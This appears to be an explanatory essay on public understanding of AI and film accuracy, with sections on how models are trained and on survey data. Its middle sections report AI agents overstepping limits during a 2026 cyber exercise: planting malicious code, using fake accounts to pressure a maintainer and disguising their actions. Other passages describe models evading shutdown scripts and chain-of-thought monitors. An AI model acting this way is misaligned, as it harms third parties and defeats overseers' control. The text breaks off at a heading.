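# What the Public Understands About AI Research, and Whether Films Can Convey It Accurately

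## What would a film have to get right to be accurate about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising a face. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments requested after a 2023 summit, puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. Few of them have any reason to know how developers build these systems, but a great many have seen films about AI, and in a fair share of those films the machine tries to wipe out humanity. Some AI researchers now argue seriously that a future system could do this, while others call that hype.

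A film can therefore get the engineering badly wrong and still convey why some researchers are afraid, or get every screen and keyboard right and misrepresent the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. To tell the difference, viewers need to know something about how the systems work and what that argument claims.

### Making a language model

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, instead of writing most of the rules, developers set up a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, show it examples, and keep changing the numbers until its outputs improve. People in the field call the numbers weights, and the program together with its weights a model. In today's models, the weights sit on connections between layers of simple processing units, and each layer transforms its input and passes the result to the next. Bengio and colleagues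 explain that in a model for images, the early layers may come to detect edges, though nobody programs them to, and the later ones may combine edges into faces.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They gather an enormous quantity of writing and feed it in piece by piece. Given "The kettle has just", the model outputs a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, every fragment of a word). In the original text, the next word is "boiled". A formula converts the model's error into a single number, the loss, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, and the training software adjusts all the weights at once: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. It repeats this for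 each piece of text, through trillions of words.

Text prediction is easy to underrate. A model predicts the last line of a proof better if it has learned something about proofs, and the same is true of recipes, alibis and computer code.

The first stage produces a model that continues text but isn't necessarily helpful, so developers train it further. People or other models grade its answers, and for mathematics and programming a checker can test whether an answer works. The same procedure of small changes then makes the high-scoring kind of output more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. A chatbot is one of these models with a chat window attached.

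An agent is the same model inside a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop then repeats, sometimes for many hours. The weights usually stay fixed throughout, and the same weights can be used to suggest a dinner recipe or to work through a computer network overnight.

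### Why its makers cannot read off what it has learned

Developers can print out every weight, but they learn very little from doing so, because training rewards good outputs whether or not people can interpret the weights. Any one ability is spread across a huge number of unlabeled weights. Bengio and colleagues say that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The prompts had described a simulation, and Anthropic said the models appeared to have taken the real targets for part of it. It based this explanation on what the models had written in their chains of thought. By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims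 about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. Its staff had by then rerun the episodes from various midpoints with altered evidence, questioned the models and measured their internal activity. The measurements "weakly suggested" that in some cases what one model wrote did not match its internal state. A search of the training data found no single root cause.

These people made the model and had complete access to it and to the records of its training. A film is inaccurate if it shows a programmer scrolling through the code and finding the line that turned the machine bad, because no such line exists.

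### An incident from July 2026

Developers can watch how a model behaves. Researchers speak of misalignment when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. A well-documented case occurred during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that examines leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

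In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It submitted a change containing malicious code and set up several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The team found no resulting harm.

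The model used deception to finish the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone; deception, in AISI's words, "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI is cautious about how much to conclude from this, because its staff had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and the public does not get the models in that state. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, though the agent misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. No agent escaped the sealed environment, and AISI had provided the internet connection. Showing a breakout would make a better scene but would misrepresent what happened.

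The model might have honestly mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, since it had called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this for AISI by replaying the run with simulated tools. They stopped the replay just before the attack and rewrote the model's summary of its own work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three samples out of 25.

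The model often had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as unreal. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have that file too. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. As the investigators point out, a weakness of the replays is that the setting really was simulated. They left one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison because it identified the setting as simulated so often that they couldn't trust the result.

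### The argument that AI could end humanity

The July incident was a nuisance to a few strangers. Existential risk means something of a different order, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The argument for it has many versions. A leading one, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays out in order to attack two of them. Most of the dispute fits into a chain of four:

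1. AI systems become far more capable than they are now, and act on their own.
2. Their goals are not reliably the ones their makers intended.
3. Very different goals give them the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, so they do both. (This is instrumental convergence.)
4. People fail to correct or stop them, and lose control for good.

All four links in the chain have to hold, which partly explains why clever people reach such different estimates. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 41% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each link 30% arrives at less than 1%.

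The serious doubt about capability is that present methods may stop producing gains. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030 for lack of data or energy, and also plausible that it will speed up dramatically once AI does more of the research. Progress had not levelled off by the end of 2026. AISI says the July incident happened partly because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

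People who believe in the risk can point to a few examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, hoarded the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad discusses both examples in a paper but finds them unconvincing, because those systems were very simple, while a language model is trained on text about what people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, by then an old model, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

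That reply was stronger in June 2026, when Thorstad made it, than it was by the autumn, because Järviniemi and colleagues found a model that gives the right answer about harm when questioned but does the harmful thing when it is deep in a task. Understanding human values turns out to be easier than acting on them. But Thorstad's further point still holds. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but the argument needs one so indifferent to human disempowerment that its other aims outweigh the loss. No example on record comes near that, including Mythos 5, which was reckless about strangers while pursuing an exercise that people had set it.

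Instrumental convergence is the least familiar link and the one films most often leave out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Russell's version, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, is "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot with no fear of death would still try to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

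Alexander Turner and colleagues have studied this mathematically, defining the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four final states, one of which is "switched off" and three of which it can reach only by staying on. If its goal is picked at random, so that each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a three-in-four chance that the goal favours staying on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a wide class of environments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing a system whenever it grabs power may end up rewarding it for doing so discreetly, because trainers can punish only what they notice.

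The best objection is that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it above everything else. Thorstad could use money for many goals but does not rob banks, because fairness and the welfare of others also matter. An agent with many goals weighs them against each other. The usefulness of power would lead a system to take over the world only if the system wanted power enough to override everything else, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows this. But the objection depends on the system having scruples strong enough to affect its decision when it could take power, so the dispute returns to whether training reliably gives it any.

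Almost everyone's first thought about correcting an AI is to shut it down. Thorstad (2026) defends a careful version of that idea in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the most thorough experiment so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models dodged the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, both OpenAI models, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance. The maths problems were also low-stakes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had to cause a catastrophe to stay on.

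Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The July incident provides evidence on both sides. Once AISI's staff knew, they stopped the agents within an hour, and no agent resisted. But it took them three days to find out, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a type of monitor that reviews the chain of thought afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its surroundings seem simulated.

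### What AI experts disagree about

Experts disagree widely about "P(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, at under 1%. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, about one in ten. Of these, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety; 87 reached the final third of the questions.

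Their opinions clustered into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of the whole sample agreed), that we can always turn them off (35%) and that people overstate the catastrophic risks (43%). The other saw AI as developing into an uncontrollable agent and expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems, as 51% of the sample did. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people must have thought the risks were both exaggerated and worth worrying about.

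More surprisingly, only 21% of the experts knew the instrumental convergence argument well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract says just 21% had "heard of" it, which understates the number who had.) The alignment problem, the general difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, was better known, with 47% knowing it at least fairly well. A director who hires a machine learning professor as an adviser may well still misrepresent the argument, even if the computer screens in the film are accurate.

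Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since people who knew concepts such as instrumental convergence worried more. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing that concept and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry also have more reason to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field also gave everyone a short passage to read, in some cases a well-known argument for taking the risk seriously, and opinions barely changed. A single passage is a small intervention, but one would expect it to have some effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

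### Four tests of accuracy

A film about AI can now face four separate tests.

- Facts: whether the events, people and abilities that the film presents as real are real.
- Mechanism: whether the system in the film works the way such systems work.
- Argument: whether the film's reasons for thinking AI dangerous, or safe, are the ones that people who hold the view give, without a missing step.
- Evidence: whether viewers come away with a fair idea of how well supported a claim is and how much informed people dispute it.

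In an invented but familiar kind of film scene, a scientist stands in a ruined laboratory and says of the machine, "It became self-aware and decided to kill us."

Whether the line is factually accurate depends largely on the kind of film. No AI system has done this, so the line is false in a documentary about the present but acceptable as the premise of a thriller set in 2045. "Self-aware" is also ambiguous. Researchers do speak of awareness in a narrow, measurable sense. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues track how often a model writes that it may be undergoing an evaluation. Whether a model has experiences is a different question, and there is no agreed test for it.

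The line gets the mechanism mostly wrong. "Became" suggests a moment of waking, but training changes the weights in tiny steps, and they ordinarily stay fixed afterward. Worse, the line makes consciousness the cause of the danger. In AISI's explanation of July 2026, a hard task, a persistent agent and an open connection were enough, whether or not Mythos 5 was conscious. "Decided" is acceptable, since an agent does select one action over another and engineers talk that way themselves.

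The line gets the argument most wrong, because it replaces unintended goals and instrumental convergence with a motive, apparently a murderous one. In the researchers' version, the AI doesn't need to hate anyone. People die because they are in the way, because they might interfere, or because the quickest way to achieve some mundane objective kills them, as in Russell's story of the tumours. The line also doesn't explain why no one stopped the machine. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". A screenwriter could fix much of this with a few more words: "We gave it a job, and it worked out that we might stop it finishing." This version gives the machine a goal and a reason to resist, and the rest of the film can show how the people lost.

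Even the corrected line misrepresents the evidence if it stands alone, because the scientist states it flatly, with no sign that every link in the chain has able critics. A single line of dialogue can't convey that, but a whole film can, by having a second character argue the opposing case persuasively. People disagree about how much room that character deserves. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's 99% estimate would think that a film in which the sceptic wins makes its audience complacent about a mortal danger, while someone who accepts LeCun's figure would think that a film with no sceptic presents remote speculation as fact.

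## What does the public know about how AI systems work?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a tool like ChatGPT is actually doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the institute's public dataset on the website of the education researcher Punya Mishra, gives the results:

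- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% thought it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned.
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

Only the answer about guessing words counts as correct. Regular chatbot users did no better than anyone else, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database.

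The four shares add up to 100%, so the results show nobody as unsure, although 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot and many of those people had presumably never wondered how one works. Random guessing would give each answer 25%, so the 28% who chose word prediction are poor evidence that even a quarter of Americans know about it. People did prefer some answers, since more than seven times as many chose the database as chose the hidden human. But probably few of them had a settled theory before they saw the question, and a lookup was the description that sounded most like the computers they knew.

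Respondents did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write, with 39% choosing the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. On this question, frequent users and graduates were more likely to be right, while older people leaned towards the answer about rules. Someone who believes that answer will see nothing odd in a film where a programmer finds the line of code that turned the machine bad. Those who chose typed-in answers were partly right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a stage of training, after the mass reading, that uses curated pairs of instructions and responses.

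Searchlight also asked what it means when an AI "hallucinates", the field's word for stating something false as if it were fact. About half (51%) knew. Another 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. People can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing this term, so these answers don't support the conclusion, in the analysis on Mishra's site, that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, three-quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major or minor reason.

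### Is the answer key right?

ChatGPT could already search the web when Searchlight ran its survey. To do this, the product sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model reads. The model then writes its answer as usual, one word fragment at a time. A respondent who had seen a chatbot list its sources might reasonably have chosen the database answer. Most chatbot users (86%) told Pew that they search for information with chatbots, and 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries that now appear above ordinary search results.

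Lin distinguishes three places where information can be held. Some is in the weights, as a compressed and lossy version of the training text. Some is in the context, the text the model is processing at that moment. The rest is in outside sources, such as websites, documents and user profiles, from which the product can retrieve it. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding retrieved material raised the accuracy of GPT-4, now an old model, by roughly a third to a half.

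So "looks it up" is partly right about the product but wrong about the model. "The exact answer in a database" is wrong about both, because no record holds the finished reply. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, includes a teaching card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". According to the card, the model cannot look anything up internally, though it can launch a browser. What the model writes and what the browser finds "do not necessarily correspond", so a chatbot can fetch a correct page and then misreport it.

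The analysis on Mishra's site suggests that believing in the database leads people to trust false answers, because they think they are reading verified facts. This is plausible, but the analysis gives no figures to support the link.

Other researchers mark the question the same way Searchlight does. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants received an explanation of how language models work and then took a short quiz on it. One question was how the models generate text. The right answer was "By repeatedly predicting the next most likely word", and "By using search engines" was a wrong one. That is a fair check on whether people followed the lesson, but in a national poll about ChatGPT, people would lose marks for saying it uses search engines, which they can see it do. A better poll would ask separately where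 the information came from and what put the sentences together.

Lin accepts word prediction as an accurate description of the mechanism but objects when people treat it as the whole story, or as proof that nothing impressive can be going on. Later training changes the probabilities a model assigns to words, and an agent acts by predicting the next word. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

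Searchlight's version uses the verb "guessing", which makes matters worse because it suggests carelessness. Someone who had just watched a chatbot solve a hard maths problem might have rejected the answer for that reason alone. A person could just as easily make the opposite mistake by getting Searchlight's question right, concluding that a word-guesser is harmless, and then not believing that Mythos 5 set up fake accounts to pressure a stranger. None of the survey questions on this subject tests whether people know that a chatbot's underlying model can also run commands on a computer.

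### What people have heard, and what comes to mind

Nearly all adults in the United States have now heard of AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about it, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the figures were 26%, 59% and 15%. Until 2025, Pew began the question by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It dropped that explanation in 2026, but the change can't account for much of the increase, because the share who had heard a lot had already reached 47% under the old wording.

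In the same survey, Pew asked for the first time "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in their own words, and Pew's staff sorted the replies into groups. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the replies in that second group. Images and videos got 7%, generative AI and language models 6%, and search engines 3%. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned AI agents, five months before agents caused the incident at AISI.

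So films don't dominate what Americans first associate with AI, at least not any more. But first associations are a weak guide to beliefs, because they mostly reflect what people have encountered lately. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still picture the Terminator when somebody mentions the end of the world. Similarly, only a small share thought of search engines first, but far more people in Searchlight's survey described a chatbot as if it were a search engine.

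*From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people for metaphors for AI and tracked their answers month by month. Over time, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer, a search engine or a mirror and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. The researchers also used the metaphors to estimate how warm and competent people thought AI was. Perceived warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. The models improved greatly during this period, so people were probably not responding to changes in capability. The most likely cause is that they had spent more time with software that talks to them politely.

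### Claimed knowledge and tested knowledge

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mainly from the United States and Britain, found that most surveys ask people to rate their own understanding of AI and only a few test it. In an official British survey in May 2023, 19% of respondents said they could explain in detail what AI is, and another 53% said they could give a partial explanation. In a survey from 2019 or slightly earlier, researchers had asked over a thousand British people to define AI. They judged 42% of the attempts plausible, and a quarter of respondents thought AI simply meant robots. Some of the gap must be real learning, since ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but the 2023 survey didn't check whether people could give the explanations they claimed.

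*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a six-question quiz that Pew used to test 11,004 American adults' knowledge of AI in December 2022. Each question had four options and a "not sure". One asked which of these uses AI in email: marking a message as read once the user opens it, scheduling a message for later, sorting messages by time and date, or categorising a message as spam. The correct answer, spam, was chosen by 51%, the lowest score on the quiz. The highest was 68%, for fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep. The average score was 3.7 out of six, and 30% of people answered every question correctly.

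This quiz gives some support to self-reports. Of the people who said they had heard a lot about AI, 47% answered all six questions correctly, compared with 4% of those who had heard nothing. But having heard a lot doesn't mean being well informed, since just over half of that group missed at least one question, though none were hard. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calculating that the quiz best distinguishes among people slightly below average and does poorly among people who know a great deal.

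Between 20% and 27% of people chose "not sure" on each question. Women chose it more often than men every time, as they do in quizzes on science and politics, so men's greater willingness to guess may explain part of the gap in full marks (38% of men and 23% of women). On Searchlight's question, people who were similarly unsure seem to have chosen the database answer.

Recognising AI is also much easier than understanding it. Someone can know that an online shop uses AI to recommend products and have no idea whether programmers wrote the rules for it. One item in Pew's answer key was questionable, because it counted "a chatbot that immediately answers customer questions" as AI when many customer-service chatbots in 2022 followed prewritten scripts. The 21% who told Searchlight that ChatGPT works this way may have been thinking of a chatbot on their bank's website.

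There is less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. The review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues covers one large international survey, from October 2022, in which 82% of people had heard of AI. The share was above 90% in South Korea, China, Finland, Singapore and India, compared with 75% in the United States. Overall, 68% had used common tools that rely on AI, but 41% didn't know that these tools use it. Half were unaware that email filters use AI, compared with only a quarter for virtual assistants. This difference makes sense, because an assistant speaks to people, who don't see email filters working.

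### The Future of Life Institute's score

The most ambitious attempt to measure what Americans know about current AI is a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its write-up, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), accuses the leading companies of racing towards superhuman systems while many of them "actively hamper efforts to create any meaningful guardrails". It presents the results as a clear mandate for policymakers to impose independent oversight.

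The consultancy Bryson Gillette carried out the poll of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents saw a list of things an AI system might do and said whether AI can already do each one, will be able to in two to three years, four to nine years, or ten or more years, or never will. They could also say they weren't sure. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scores each person's answers out of 16 and sorts people into three groups. The last two columns below show how many people in each group described their own knowledge of AI as "basic" or "working".

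| Group | Correct answers | Share of sample | Say "basic" | Say "working" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12–16 | 24% | 45% | 35% |
| Moderate | 8–11 | 61% | 42% | 31% |
| Low | 0–7 | 15% | 35% | 24% |

"Moderate" is a generous label. If the pollsters accepted any answer other than "already can" for the things AI could not do, someone tossing a coin for each item would average eight correct answers and land in the moderate group 56% of the time. The public as a whole did better than coin tossing, which would put only about 4% of people in the high group.

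Most respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Most were also right, according to the survey's answer key, that it can't experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. But just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer its ability to take action against being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter's experiment, in which leading models evaded a shutdown script, supports the pollsters' answer on shutdown, though a clear instruction stopped most of the resistance. So someone who knew the experiment well might have hesitated between "already can" and "within 2–3 years".

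The items cover deception and shutdown, topics familiar to people who follow the debate about AI risk but perhaps not to a good engineer who ignores it. The score therefore partly measures exposure to the sponsor's concerns, which makes it harder to use in explaining who fears extinction.

Such an answer key also goes out of date. The question of whether AI can run a successful company had a defensible answer in the autumn of 2025, but a pollster would have to check that answer again before reusing the question a year later. If the public's score then changed, the cause might be the new key rather than anything people had learned. For the question about "genuine emotions," no agreed test could show whether the key is right.

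As the table shows, the high and moderate groups described their own knowledge almost identically, and all three groups used AI about as much as adults overall, though the low scorers included more people who had never tried it. This matches Searchlight's finding that regular users know no more than others about what ChatGPT is doing. Bryson Gillette also found that frequent users, people in the technology industry, and people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to hold opinions similar to the low scorers'. Some of these people surely overrate their knowledge, but some work in the industry, and a test of what AI can do, written for a campaigning organisation, may not measure what an engineer knows about how AI does it.

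### Do people think chatbots are conscious?

Either a sixth or two-thirds of people think that some current AIs are sentient, meaning capable of feeling, depending on the question. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation Sentience Institute, reports a figure of about 17% for Americans. The institute found almost the same figure, 18%, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

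The two-thirds figure comes from a study of 300 people published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. According to TrendWatching, a firm that follows consumer trends, 67% attributed "some degree of consciousness" to ChatGPT. TechRadar's headline, *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*, leaves out "some degree of." This omission matters because the 67% includes everyone who didn't rule consciousness out, even those who thought there might be only a faint trace of it.

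A third survey, which asked for probabilities, helps reconcile the two results. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives and feels things, such as sounds or pain, from its own point of view. Then they asked part of each sample how likely it was that some AI system already had it. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large numbers. Someone who answers 5% would probably say no when Sentience Institute asks whether any current AI is sentient, but might not rule it out on a graded scale.

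The evidence on how using AI affects these beliefs is mixed. In the study of 300 people, those more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. But surveys by Sentience Institute found that the share of Americans who see AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to its earlier level by 2026, even though use of AI grew rapidly. If talking to chatbots steadily persuaded people that AI has feelings, that share should have kept rising. Perhaps the people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT were also its heaviest early users.

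People seem to be split on whether AI assistants have intentions, which are different from feelings. In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 353 US adults whether their main AI assistant has intentions. According to Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% said it probably or definitely does not, with a margin of error of almost seven points. It is hard to say who is right. Lin would reserve words such as "intention" for carefully specified roles in how a system works. An agent that keeps trying new ways to finish its task arguably has an intention in that limited sense, with no feelings involved.

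In the survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, the public and the researchers differed more over which abilities require consciousness. A majority of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work at human level as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. The survey asked about a range of such abilities, and there was none that most of the researchers thought required it. The public was also more likely to agree that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it (59%, against 46% of the researchers). A film in which a machine must become conscious before it can outwit people will make sense to those who hold both views.

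## What does the public understand of the case that AI could end humanity?

People can hear that AI might end humanity, and worry about it, without being able to say how it would happen. Pollsters often measure the worry, but they seldom ask whether people had heard the idea before the interview, and they almost never ask anyone to explain it.

That leaves no good figure for how many people have heard of the risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in general by early 2026. In September, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the BBC, CBS and the Guardian all covered the warning. Quinnipiac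 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that later that month, only 2% of people had no answer when asked how concerned they were about AI and human survival. But people could have learned of the risk from the question itself, so the high response rate doesn't mean that they knew of it beforehand.

### How many people worry?

The share of Americans who seem to take the danger seriously ranges from 16% in a YouGov poll (2025) to 73% in a Quinnipiac poll, depending on the question. SmarterArticles describes a Yahoo News survey with a result in between, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports another from a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

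| Poll | Date | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | The most likely causes of human extinction (up to three choices) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
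| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The word "concerned" probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 27%. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned, because everyone would die, but would have to call extinction unlikely in the poll of voters. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with, since many things could threaten human survival but almost certainly won't.

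YouGov gave respondents three choices among possible disasters, and more people chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) than AI. Fewer Democrats than Republicans chose AI (12% to 18%), apparently because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. But when YouGov asked in 2026 how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, more Democrats than Republicans were concerned (46% to 37%).

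The gap between the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity and the 27% who thought it likely to cause extinction is harder to explain. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society rather than killing everyone. The Yahoo News sample also included adults who aren't registered to vote, and earlier questions may have influenced people's answers. Still, the phrasing would presumably make less difference if people had thought the matter through. Answers also depend on the time frame. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

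Journalists often interpret poll results when they report them. In one week of September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, while Landymore (2026) described polling by Politico under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

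Repeating the same question is a better way to detect change. In 2023 YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could wipe out the human race. By the end of 2024 the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and it rose again in YouGov's polling between March and June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Politics or distrust of the companies seems a more likely cause of the increase than people learning the argument, since it would be odd for only liberals to have learned it.

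Few people act as though they expect extinction. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Another 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's headline says they "don't care", but some may feel helpless or expect the danger to arrive long after the next election. Others may have given a quick answer to a strange question.

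People can also worry about AI and human survival without accepting the argument about misalignment. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, asking how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, and fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about its use by criminals, by terrorists or for surveillance. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist with a virus or a dictator, rather than a machine that resists its makers.

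### What people say in their own words

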